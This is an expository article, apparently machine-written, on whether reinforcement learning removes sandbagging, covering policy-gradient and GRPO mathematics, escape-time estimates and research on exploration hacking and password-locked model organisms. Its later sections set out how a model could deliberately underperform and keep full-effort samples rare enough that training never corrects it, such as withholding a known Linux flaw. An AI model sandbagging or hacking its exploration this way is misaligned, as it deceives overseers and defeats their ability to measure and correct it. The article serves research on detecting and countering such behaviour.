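# Whether rare full-effort samples make sandbagging unstable under reinforcement learning

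## How reinforcement learning changes a model, and what sandbagging is

Sandbagging is when an AI model deliberately performs worse than it can. It is a concern mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers rely partly on measured performance to decide how to restrict a model and what work to give it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding good work should eliminate sandbagging, but the algorithm learns from the model's own attempts, and a sandbagging model makes those attempts bad on purpose.

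A sandbagging model might be able to write a correct program for a certain problem but submit a working one only once in 1,000 attempts. If a developer trains this model for 1,000 steps, sampling 64 attempts at the problem in each step and rewarding only programs that pass the tests, the whole run would contain about 64 working programs at the starting rate. One side of the debate predicts that rewarding the first few will make working programs more common, that these will earn more reward in turn, and that by step 1,000 the model will solve the problem nearly every time. The other side replies that a sandbagging model may produce working programs far less often. If it produces one in a billion attempts, the chance that 64,000 attempts include a working program is about 0.006 per cent, and the model will be much the same at step 1,000 as it was at the start.

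Both sides accept the same account of how training works. They differ over what a sandbagging model will feed into it.

### What one training step does

Researchers call the model the *policy* when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. They write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. A *sample*, or rollout, is one complete output drawn from the policy during training, including any reasoning and tool use. Each sample receives a *reward*, which may be as simple as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails.

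A raw reward means little by itself. A score of 0.6 is good on a problem where the policy usually gets 0.2 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of what the policy normally earns on that prompt, and call the difference the *advantage*. Policy-gradient methods, the family that matters here, raise the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lower the probability of samples with a negative one. For a batch of $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ drawn for a prompt $x$, the update follows the direction

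$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make sample $y_i$ more likely, and the advantage $\hat A_i$ sets how far to move them in that direction or, if it is negative, in the opposite one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) states the formula as an average over a finite batch of samples, and most of the argument about sandbagging depends on the batch being finite.

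The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. The aim is to increase the expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, where the sum runs over every possible output. Its gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. This is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sample leaves the average unchanged, since $\sum_y \pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\sum_y \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. The baseline is used to make the estimate less noisy, which is also how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it.

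The exact gradient weights every possible output by its probability, but the sampled estimate includes only the outputs that appear in the batch.

A policy with only two outputs shows the difference. Suppose it writes a working program with probability $p$ and a broken one with probability $1-p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $\theta$ is the policy's only weight. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for the working program and $-p$ for the broken one. If the working program earns a reward of 1 and the broken one earns 0, the exact gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.001, which is small but positive, so following it makes working programs more likely.

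Now draw eight samples and use their average reward as the baseline. If all eight programs are broken, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the update is 0. If one of the eight works, the average is 1/8, the working program has an advantage of 7/8, and each broken one has an advantage of −1/8. The update comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left[\tfrac{7}{8}(1-p) + 7\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\,p\right] = \tfrac{7}{64} \approx 0.11,$$

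whatever the value of $p$. So the small exact gradient reaches the model as long stretches of nothing, broken by an occasional push about a hundred times larger. A rarer working program makes the pushes less frequent. It does not make them weaker.

If the developer had instead fixed the baseline at 0.5, eight broken programs would each have an advantage of −0.5, and training would make them less likely. If the model could produce only one broken program and one working one, the working one would then become more likely. But a language model has a vast number of possible outputs, and most of the probability that one bad answer loses goes to other answers the policy already favours, which for a sandbagging model are also bad.

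### GRPO and the group that ties

Much recent work on sandbagging under training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a language model mathematics. It builds the baseline out of the samples themselves:

1. The policy draws a group of $G$ samples for the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each sample a reward $r_i$.
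3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: $$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$
4. Every token (word or word fragment) in a sample receives that sample's advantage.
5. The algorithm raises or lowers the log-probability of those tokens accordingly. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can gain by moving a probability, and a separate term, the KL penalty, discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.
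6. The updated policy draws new samples, and the cycle starts again.

If one sample in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct sample gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. Clipping has no effect when every update uses fresh samples, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out for a close variant of GRPO. The reward-driven part of the update is then the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, as above.

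Suppose instead that all samples in the group earn the same reward $c$. Each numerator is then $c - c = 0$. The standard deviation is also 0, so to avoid dividing by it, implementations either define the advantage as 0 in this case or add a small constant to the denominator, as *BV-Blend* (2026) does in its proof. Either way, the advantages are 0. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) states that the reward-driven gradient is then exactly zero and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the weights. This penalty pulls the model towards the reference copy, which is usually the model from before reinforcement learning, so if that model sandbagged, the penalty pulls towards sandbagging.

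With rewards of 1 and 0, a group is tied exactly when all its samples are right or all are wrong. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses this condition to count how many prompts supply any signal. In the opening example, with one working program per 1,000 attempts and groups of 64, about 6 per cent of groups contain a working program at the start, and the other 94 per cent provide no training signal. Sixty-four different broken programs all score 0, so GRPO treats them the same as 64 copies of one broken program. Finer grading breaks such ties, but the update may then only favour slightly less bad answers over worse ones.

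Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from Schulman and colleagues, usually takes its baseline from a second learned model, the value function, which predicts the expected reward. A batch of equally bad samples can therefore still produce an update when the value function's prediction is wrong, but that update is computed only from the samples in the batch.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports that GRPO made the model's majority answer over several attempts more accurate on two mathematics benchmarks, but did not raise the chance that at least one of those attempts was correct. Training apparently made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But if a sandbagging model already has the ability, the developer only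 needs training to make its good answers more frequent.

### Sandbagging, exploration hacking and full-effort samples

Some definitions of sandbagging are broader than others. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier definition, strategic underperformance on an evaluation, which covers only tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberate underperformance in general, which includes holding back on security review or alignment research. The broader definition suits a discussion of training, where a model may underperform on any task that earns reward.

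Nobody can tell from a model's scores alone whether it is underperforming deliberately. Experimenters mostly get around this with *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that it can be studied. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on at least one evaluation by a statistically significant margin of at least ten percentage points. The password could not contain any help with the task. Passing this test shows that a model has an ability it does not display without the password, but does not establish a motive. Taylor and colleagues call their models an imperfect proxy for strategic sandbagging.

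A sandbagging model sometimes fails to follow its rule for underperforming. Any sample in which this happens is a *departure*, whether or not the result is good. A *full-effort sample* is a departure in which the model does the task as well as it can. For example, if the rule is to hand in broken programs, a program that passes half the tests by accident is a departure, but only a program as good as the model can write is a full-effort sample. The *full-effort rate*, $p$, is the probability that one sample from the sandbagging model is a full-effort sample. In the opening example, it was one in 1,000 for one side and one in a billion for the other.

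Jang and colleagues define *exploration hacking* as an agent strategically altering its exploration (the range of outputs its policy tries) during reinforcement learning in order to influence the outcome of the training. Their formal definition has two conditions. First, on a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the policy must produce the outputs the developer wants so rarely that they have a negligible effect on the update. Second, the model must still be able to produce those outputs, which would show if a similar prompt or a small change to the weights brought them out.

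A model that deliberately fails a one-off test is sandbagging but not exploration hacking, because it isn't being trained. A model can also hack exploration without sandbagging, if it earns full marks but tries only the high-scoring outputs that fit its own preferences. The disputed case is a model that does both, by keeping its good outputs so improbable during training that the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

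Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) separates hiding an ability from refusing to acquire one. A model that hides an ability knows which outputs would score well and can avoid them, while a model that avoids learning may not know. For example, a model facing ten plausible approaches to a problem might pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, so that training never reveals, even to the model, which approach was best. A full-effort sample would not show the missing skill in this case, because the model does not have it yet. The dispute over rare good samples is therefore mainly about hidden abilities.

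### Why developers need to know

Developers already use reinforcement learning to estimate the worst a model could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Acting as an attacker would, the team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and then trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Scores on many biology benchmarks rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed the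 simulated network attacks without hints. On average the retrained models scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The hacking result is close to a flat reward curve, and Wallace and colleagues attribute it to inability. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues are probably right, because training the model to imitate successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 brought no improvement either, and a model that was merely holding back would more likely have benefited. However, a model that was failing deliberately might also give up early and guess. They list small training sets, simple tools and gaps in knowledge among the reasons their estimate might be too low, but not deliberate underperformance.

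Tests that don't train the model can be a poor substitute for training it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a team with 160 person-hours read transcripts, varied prompts and probed the internal activations of five models. It classified only one correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two actual sandbaggers. The opposing team had built the models to mislead it, so this is a hard case, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

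The same question arises when a model is trained to do useful work. Redwood Research lists safety research, monitoring other models and producing training data among the jobs where sandbagging would be especially harmful. If a model trained for such a job makes no progress, the developer cannot tell from the training curve alone whether it lacks the skill or is withholding it. Progress is ambiguous too, because a model could let its reward rise for a while before holding it well below what it can achieve, as Jang and colleagues point out.

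## The argument that a few full-effort samples are enough

When reinforcement learning rewards a full-effort sample, the next one becomes more likely, so a sandbagging model has to keep such samples rare at every step of training. People who expect reinforcement learning to end sandbagging argue that this feedback loop corrects the model on the task where the sample occurs, and that the correction then spreads to tasks where none has occurred. A simple mathematical model shows exactly how the feedback loop runs, but the spread depends on how neural networks generalise, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

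### The feedback loop

The two-output policy from the previous section is enough to show the loop. Let one output be full effort, with probability $p$, and the other a deliberately poor answer, and let the grader give full effort $\Delta$ more reward. The policy's only weight, $\theta$, is then the *log-odds* of full effort, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half and about −6.9 when $p$ is 0.001. With this reward gap, the exact gradient becomes $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. If the algorithm takes small steps, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds therefore grow on average at

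$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p(1-p),$$

where $t$ counts training steps. Some analyses give each output its own adjustable score instead of one shared weight. In that case, as the equations in *Small steps no more* (2025) show, the two scores move by this amount in opposite directions, so the log-odds grow twice as fast and all the times below halve.

The *escape time* is how long $p$ takes to rise from its starting value $p_0$ to one half. What follows is a worked example, not a published result. Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the full-effort rate itself grows at $\eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$, and integrating gives

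$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For small $p_0$, the escape time is about $1/p_0 + 2\ln(1/p_0)$ in units of $1/(\eta\Delta)$. The escape takes roughly 108 units from a starting rate of 1 per cent, 1,013 from 0.1 per cent and a million from one in a million. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, each unit is ten steps.

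Growth is slow at first because, when $p$ is small, the policy rarely produces the output that the algorithm could reinforce, and a given rise in the log-odds adds very little probability. Both effects weaken as $p$ grows, so while $p$ is small, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A model that starts at 0.1 per cent needs 1,013 units to reach one half. About 905 of these pass before $p$ reaches 1 per cent, another 95 before it reaches 10 per cent, and only 13 after that. A developer would see an almost flat reward curve for most of the run and then a sudden jump, so a flat curve does not by itself show that the sandbagging is stable.

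The smooth equation also doesn't show how few full-effort samples the policy needs to escape sandbagging. Suppose the algorithm draws one sample per step, with a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 for full effort and 0 otherwise, and no baseline. Poor answers then change nothing, and each full-effort sample adds $1-p$ to the log-odds, which at first multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If $p$ starts at one in 1,000, the eighth full-effort sample takes it past one half. The expected wait is 1,000 attempts for the first full-effort sample, 369 for the second, 137 for the third, 51 for the fourth, and only two or three for the eighth. If $p$ starts at one in a million, the wait is much longer, but the policy needs only 15 full-effort samples, less than twice as many.

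A real language model has billions of weights that many outputs share, so its training configuration does not give the value of $\eta$ in these units. The calculation shows how strongly the time depends on $p$, but it does not predict how many steps a particular run would take.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

The loop can start only if $p$ is above zero. Language models turn scores, called logits, into probabilities with a *softmax*, which gives option $a$ the probability $e^{\theta(a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{\theta(a')}$. This is positive for any finite logits because exponentials are positive. The probability of a whole program is a product of such token probabilities, so a full-effort answer always has a positive probability, though it may be extremely small, unless the developer's sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens.

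A positive probability of success would be of little use if training could drive it down faster than the policy produces successes. Training does reinforce poor answers that earn some reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2023) proves that the decline cannot continue indefinitely for one kind of learner in a *bandit*, a simple problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ actions and receives a noisy reward that depends only on that action. This learner keeps one logit per action, samples from the softmax and follows the sampled policy gradient, with no bonus for trying new things. If its constant learning rate is small enough, the probability of the best action tends to 1 *almost surely* (with probability 1).

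The proof relies on the factor $1-\pi_\theta(a)$ in the softmax update. This factor is close to zero when the policy already picks an action nearly every time, so reinforcing that action again barely changes the logits. No action's probability can therefore fall faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ has no upper limit, so the learner keeps drawing every action, however rarely, for as long as it trains. Each draw gives the best action a chance to gain on the others, and in the long run its average gain outweighs the noise.

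Mei and colleagues required an impractically small learning rate. The limit was about 0.00007 for a four-action problem in *Small steps no more*, a later paper by an overlapping team. That paper removes the limit and proves convergence for any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to policies whose logits are a linear function of shared features, provided the features meet certain conditions. This is a step towards language models, in which outputs share weights, but deep networks are not linear in their weights, and no theorem of this kind covers them.

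Both bandit proofs also assume that no two actions have the same average reward. Language-model training often breaks this assumption, since every program that fails its tests scores 0. Mei and colleagues believe that the theorem holds without it because, when two actions earn the same reward and both beat the policy's average, the expected update widens the more probable one's lead. In a sandbagging model, a poor answer that the grader mistakenly gave full marks would start out far more probable than an honest one, so training would tend to favor the poor answer.

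The larger gap between the theorems and practice is how long learning takes. Mei and colleagues also prove that, for some problems and starting points, the policy's expected reward stays below the best action's by at least 90 per cent of the reward gap for a period inversely proportional to that action's starting probability. This agrees with the $1/p$ in the escape time. In their simulations with ten actions, the best action started at 2 or 3 per cent and eventually took over, but only after a long plateau. Subtracting the running average reward as a baseline made the plateau longer. Their explanation is that the policy mostly picked one mediocre action, so the baseline settled near that action's reward, and the best action then earned credit only for the small difference.

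*Small steps no more* also reports simulations of a learner choosing among four actions, each with a starting probability of 25 per cent. With learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs at each setting converged quickly. With a learning rate of 100, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse action after a million steps, and with 1,000, three were. These runs are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only eventual convergence. The paper also warns that some policy-gradient variants that rescale the update more aggressively can settle permanently on a bad action. The proofs therefore support the claim that sandbagging cannot persist forever under plain policy-gradient training, but they do not automatically apply to GRPO, and they give no useful bound on how long sandbagging can last.

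### How GRPO favours a rare success

GRPO shortens the wait by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier group of eight with one correct sample, this raised the correct sample's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65. A lone success in a group of size $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so its advantage grows with the group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that Dr. GRPO, a popular variant without the division, shrinks this advantage almost threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

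The division also cancels the size of the reward gap. If seven poor answers all score 0.50 and the full-effort answer scores 0.51, the full-effort answer still gets +2.65. Noise in the other seven scores would weaken this effect.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the size of the whole update. For right-or-wrong rewards and a group with $k$ correct samples, it is exactly

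$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\right),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect samples. The formula holds for a model of any size, but it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty and assumes fresh samples. In the one-weight policy the bracket equals 1, so a lone success in a group of eight moves the log-odds by 0.33 times the learning rate, against 0.11 without the division.

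When full effort is so rare that a group of $G$ samples almost never contains two full-effort samples, it contains one with probability of about $Gp$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes the average update about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, compared with $p$ for the plain gradient. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without this division the average update is $(G-1)/G$ times the plain gradient, so larger groups make little difference. As a worked example, from a starting rate of one in a million, groups of 64 with the division would cut the escape time from about 1,000,000 units to 126,000.

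The gain is even larger in very large groups, because the average update approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Integrating as before gives an escape time of $2(1-2p_0)/\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$, or about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ for small $p_0$. The table compares this with the plain gradient for a reward gap of 1.

| Starting full-effort rate | Escape time, plain gradient | Escape time, GRPO with very large groups |
|---|---|---|
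| 1 in 100 | 108 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

A group is "very large" here only if it typically contains many full-effort samples. When one sample in a million is full-effort, that requires many millions of attempts at a single prompt in a single step. When the rate is one in 1,000, groups of eight produce on average only about 8 per cent of the update given by the large-group formula. The right-hand column therefore shows the best that normalisation could do, and ordinary group sizes fall well short of it when full effort is rare.

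Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same effect as a change of objective. GRPO in effect maximises a quantity close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$. This quantity rises steeply near zero, so a small improvement at $p = 0.001$ raises it about 16 times as much as an equal improvement at $p = 0.5$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same objective and notes that it describes exact averages, which real groups of samples only estimate.

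Davis and Recht also analyse a method that keeps sampling until it has collected a fixed number of correct answers and trains only on those. This maximises $\log p$, which is steeper still. In the one-weight policy, the escape time falls to about $\ln(1/p_0)+1$ units, or roughly 8 when the initial success rate is one in 1,000 and 15 when it is one in a million. These match the numbers of successes counted earlier, because each update is now made only after a success. The method needs fewer updates, but at a success rate of one in a million the first correct answer still takes about a million attempts. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of policy gradient will help.

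The analysis that speaks most directly of amplification is by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It follows GRPO over many rounds, keeping the KL penalty but leaving out clipping. Each round finds the best possible policy given the success rate $p_n$ of the previous one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero, the odds of success after the next round are

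$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_n(1-p_n)+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate of the reference model. The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round leaves the success rate above that of the reference model, and so does any value at which the process settles. If the reference is the sandbagging model itself, GRPO therefore raises any non-zero starting full-effort rate, despite the pull of the penalty. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

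How far the rate rises depends on the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises a starting rate of one in a million to above 99 per cent in the first round. With $\beta = 5$ and a starting rate of 0.1 per cent, it gives 35 per cent after one round and 0.15 per cent after the next. The rate falls back because the bonus for success shrinks once success is common, while each round is still calculated from the reference model's odds. Mroueh reports that this setting fails to converge. The theorem guarantees some improvement over the starting rate, but that improvement may be small.

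The jump from one in a million to 99 per cent depends on using exact averages over all possible outputs in each round, as if the algorithm had unlimited samples. In a real run that never draws a full-effort sample, the probability of full effort does not rise.

Mroueh's experiment fits this reading. He trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampling answers in groups of 16. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions, each attempted 50 times, rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. Among the few questions whose progress he plotted, those with a measured starting rate of zero hardly improved. Fifty attempts cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one in 1,000, so the model may have been able to solve some of these questions occasionally. The model was also not sandbagging, and some of the questions may have been too hard for it.

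Bay and Yearick tested the effect of the division on its own in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable weight. They took the starting success rates from an 8-billion-parameter language model's results on real mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the hardest quarter of the prompts to an average success rate of 99 per cent, against 88 per cent without the division. A third method, which replaced tied groups with fresh samples, was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because the prompts shared no weights, the simulation isolates the feedback loop on each prompt and cannot show whether progress on one would help another.

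### From one correction to many

In the discussion so far, removing sandbagging on a task has required full-effort samples from that same task. A model that sandbags on thousands of tasks might produce such samples on only a few of them. In *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (Redwood Research, March 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that those few might be enough.

Greenblatt considers a model that deliberately gives some high-scoring behaviour a very low probability. If the developer obtains a sample of this behaviour, perhaps because the model made a mistake, training on it makes the behaviour more likely. The argument depends on whether this also makes the model more likely to try other good behaviours it has been withholding. If it does, and a modest number of samples is enough, then repeatedly training on a few good samples should remove the sandbagging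 fairly quickly. To prevent this, the model would have to withhold these behaviours very reliably.

Each correction could then lead to another. A model that sandbags a little less will try some of the behaviours it was still holding back, and training reinforces those, so the model sandbags less again. This repeating process is the *cascade*. Greenblatt argues that to stop it, the model would have to let training correct its sandbagging on some kinds of behaviour while never trying others, without the correction making it more likely to try those others. He thinks this policy might be difficult to maintain.

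He hedges his conclusion with "might". It depends on generalisation, which he treats as an open empirical question, and on the developer being able to keep finding good samples. He counts his own team's experiments with password-locked models as some evidence against a *rapid* cascade.

A toy calculation shows how much the argument depends on generalisation between tasks. Suppose the log-odds of full effort on each task are the sum of two weights, one shared by all tasks, such as a general disposition to sandbag, and one specific to the task. The model gives full effort on one task 1 per cent of the time and on each of the others one time in a million. Plain policy-gradient training on the first task raises both of its weights equally. By the time the full-effort rate on that task reaches 99 per cent, half of the increase in log-odds has come from the shared weight, which multiplies the odds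 of full effort on every other task by 99. The model still sandbags on those tasks, but their full-effort rate is now about one in 10,000, and their escape time has fallen from a million units to about 10,000.

With ten leaky tasks instead of one, the shared weight accounts for most of the learning, and the odds of full effort on the other tasks rise about 4,200-fold, to roughly one in 240. This is a cascade of the kind Greenblatt describes. But if the shared weight has only a tenth as much influence on each task as the task's own weight, one leaky task raises the odds on the others by only 10 per cent. Training then stops the sandbagging on the leaky task but barely changes it elsewhere.

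Shlegeris and Stastny describe the same uncertainty in the Redwood Research analysis that distinguished hiding an ability from refusing to acquire one. A model might in effect make one general decision about whether to sandbag, or it might decide separately for each type of input. The effects of training would spread widely if it changed the general decision, but not if it changed only the decision about one type of input.

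They also explain where the first mistakes might come from. A model that can't reliably predict how the grader scores proofs or research plans will produce some high-scoring ones by accident, and training will reinforce them. Random sampling can also turn an intended failure into a success when good and bad outputs differ by only a few tokens. A model can more easily hold back a single fact, such as a password, because it can identify exactly what to leave out and is unlikely to produce it by chance.

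Sandbagging is also difficult because the same weights produce all of the model's outputs, so raising the probability of one output tends to raise the probability of similar ones. Shlegeris and Stastny conclude that the model may have to avoid some mediocre outputs as well as the best ones, in case training on the mediocre ones gradually leads it to the best.

Such a ladder could make the escape much shorter. Suppose that one program in a million is full-effort, but one in 1,000 passes half the tests and gets partial credit from the grader. Suppose also that once the model routinely passes half the tests, one in 1,000 of its attempts is a full-effort program. In the one-weight model, two escapes of about 1,013 units each would then replace one of a million units. This requires a grader that gives partial credit and a model whose half-hearted attempts are actually close to its best ones. If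 the grader only passes or fails programs, the model gets no reward for the intermediate step.

### What has to hold

For any of this to work on a real model, the full-effort rate has to be high enough for a full-effort sample to be likely within the training budget, because the loop cannot begin before the first one. At a rate of one in a million, the 64,000 attempts in the opening example would contain about 0.06 such samples on average. GRPO makes better use of a success once it occurs, but it doesn't make the first one occur any sooner.

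The grader also has to score full-effort samples higher than sandbagged ones. With the plain gradient, the escape time is inversely proportional to this reward gap, so it is a hundred times longer for a gap of 0.01 than for a gap of 1. With no gap, the log-odds do not move. GRPO can magnify a small gap, but only if the other samples' scores vary less than the gap.

The wider claim is that a few full-effort samples also end sandbagging on tasks where the model never slipped into full effort. This requires the training update to change a cause of sandbagging that the tasks share. If the model withholds effort because of one general disposition, reinforcing full effort on a few tasks could end sandbagging on the rest. But a model that has learned when to fail separately for each task may have to be corrected task by task.

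## The argument that full-effort samples can be kept from occurring

A training run draws a limited number of samples, and if none of them shows full effort, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. People who doubt that reinforcement learning will end sandbagging accept the feedback loop described above, but they argue that a model can make full-effort samples so rare that the loop never starts during the run.

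The argument dates from 2023. In their May 2025 Redwood Research analysis of strategic underperformance, Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny credit some of the ideas to Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* and Joe Carlsmith's *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*. Hubinger considered training a model on a task with reinforcement learning before testing it, which works even if the developer can only grade the task and not demonstrate it. But he concluded that such a test is reliable only if the model is not hacking its exploration, meaning deliberately avoiding the attempts that training would reinforce.

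Carlsmith stated the opposing view as the hypothesis that existing training techniques can almost always get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and people can check whether it has succeeded. In his example, a computer displays a blue banana only if someone hacks it, so anyone watching the screen can recognise success. But if the model makes only failed attempts, and nobody else knows how to hack the computer, the developer has no successful attempt to reinforce. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true. One point in its favour was that a sandbagging model takes a risk whenever it fails at a task that people can demonstrate, because they can then train it on the demonstration. A cautious model might therefore hold back only on tasks it is confident nobody else can do.

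### When avoidance is easy

Shlegeris and Stastny argue that a model can easily avoid rewarded behaviour if it already knows which action would earn the reward, and if that action is so unlike its low-scoring ones that the model would not produce it by accident, even if the developer added a lot of randomness to the sampling.

The main example meets both conditions. A model has discovered an undisclosed flaw in the Linux operating system during its initial training and is trying to keep it secret. A developer then rewards the model for breaking into Linux machines. As long as the model decides in every sample not to use the flaw, no attack that uses it appears in training. The model is also very unlikely to write such an attack by accident, because a working attack is a long and specific piece of text.

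An example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose that a full-effort answer requires the model to break its rule for underperforming at $k$ separate points, and that it does so at each point independently with probability $q$. The full-effort rate is then $p = q^k$. If the model breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time at each point, its full-effort rate is one in a million when $k = 3$ and one in 10 billion when $k = 5$. The model can therefore underperform extremely reliably overall even if it is only moderately reliable at each point.

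If a single slip is enough, $p$ equals $q$, and the same model gives full effort 1 per cent of the time. This is the case for a multiple-choice question, where the right answer is one letter away from a wrong one, and for a program that the model has spoiled with one deliberate bug. Assuming that slips are independent also favours the argument. Language models choose each token based on the text so far, so a model that has begun to solve a problem properly may well carry on, which would bring $p$ closer to $q$ than to $q^k$.

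The first condition fails when the model cannot tell which of its outputs would score well. Suppose a research problem has 100 plausible approaches, one of which works, and the model picks one at random in each sample because it wrongly expects them all to fail. It will succeed about once in 100 samples. To lower its success rate to one in a million without knowing which approach works, it would have to avoid all the plausible ones and submit obviously bad work.

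Shlegeris and Stastny are therefore pessimistic about getting a model to reveal something like a secret signal for colluding with another model, which meets both conditions. They worry much less about models that refuse to learn new skills, because such a model doesn't yet know what to avoid. They are highly uncertain overall, but they expect careful countermeasures to reduce the risk substantially. They note that many of these countermeasures depend on the model making mistakes that the developer can exploit.

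### How many full-effort samples a run contains

If a run draws $N$ samples and each is a full-effort sample with probability $p$, the expected number of full-effort samples is $Np$. The chance of drawing none is $(1-p)^N$, which for small $p$ is about $e^{-Np}$.

A run of 500 steps with 32 prompts per step and 8 samples per prompt produces 128,000 samples. At a full-effort rate of 0.1 per cent, about 128 of them would be full-effort. At one in 100,000, the run would contain 1.3 full-effort samples on average, with a 28 per cent chance of none. At one in a million, it would contain 0.13 on average, with an 88 per cent chance of none.

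Large developers train for longer. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, took 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question, or about 5.3 million samples in total. The model was not sandbagging, but the table shows what a run of that size would draw from a sandbagging model.

| Full-effort rate | Expected number in 128,000 samples | Chance of none | Expected number in 5.3 million samples | Chance of none |
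|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 128 | practically 0 | 5,325 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 28% | 53 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.13 | 88% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.013 | 99% | 0.53 | 59% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00013 | 99.99% | 0.005 | 99.5% |

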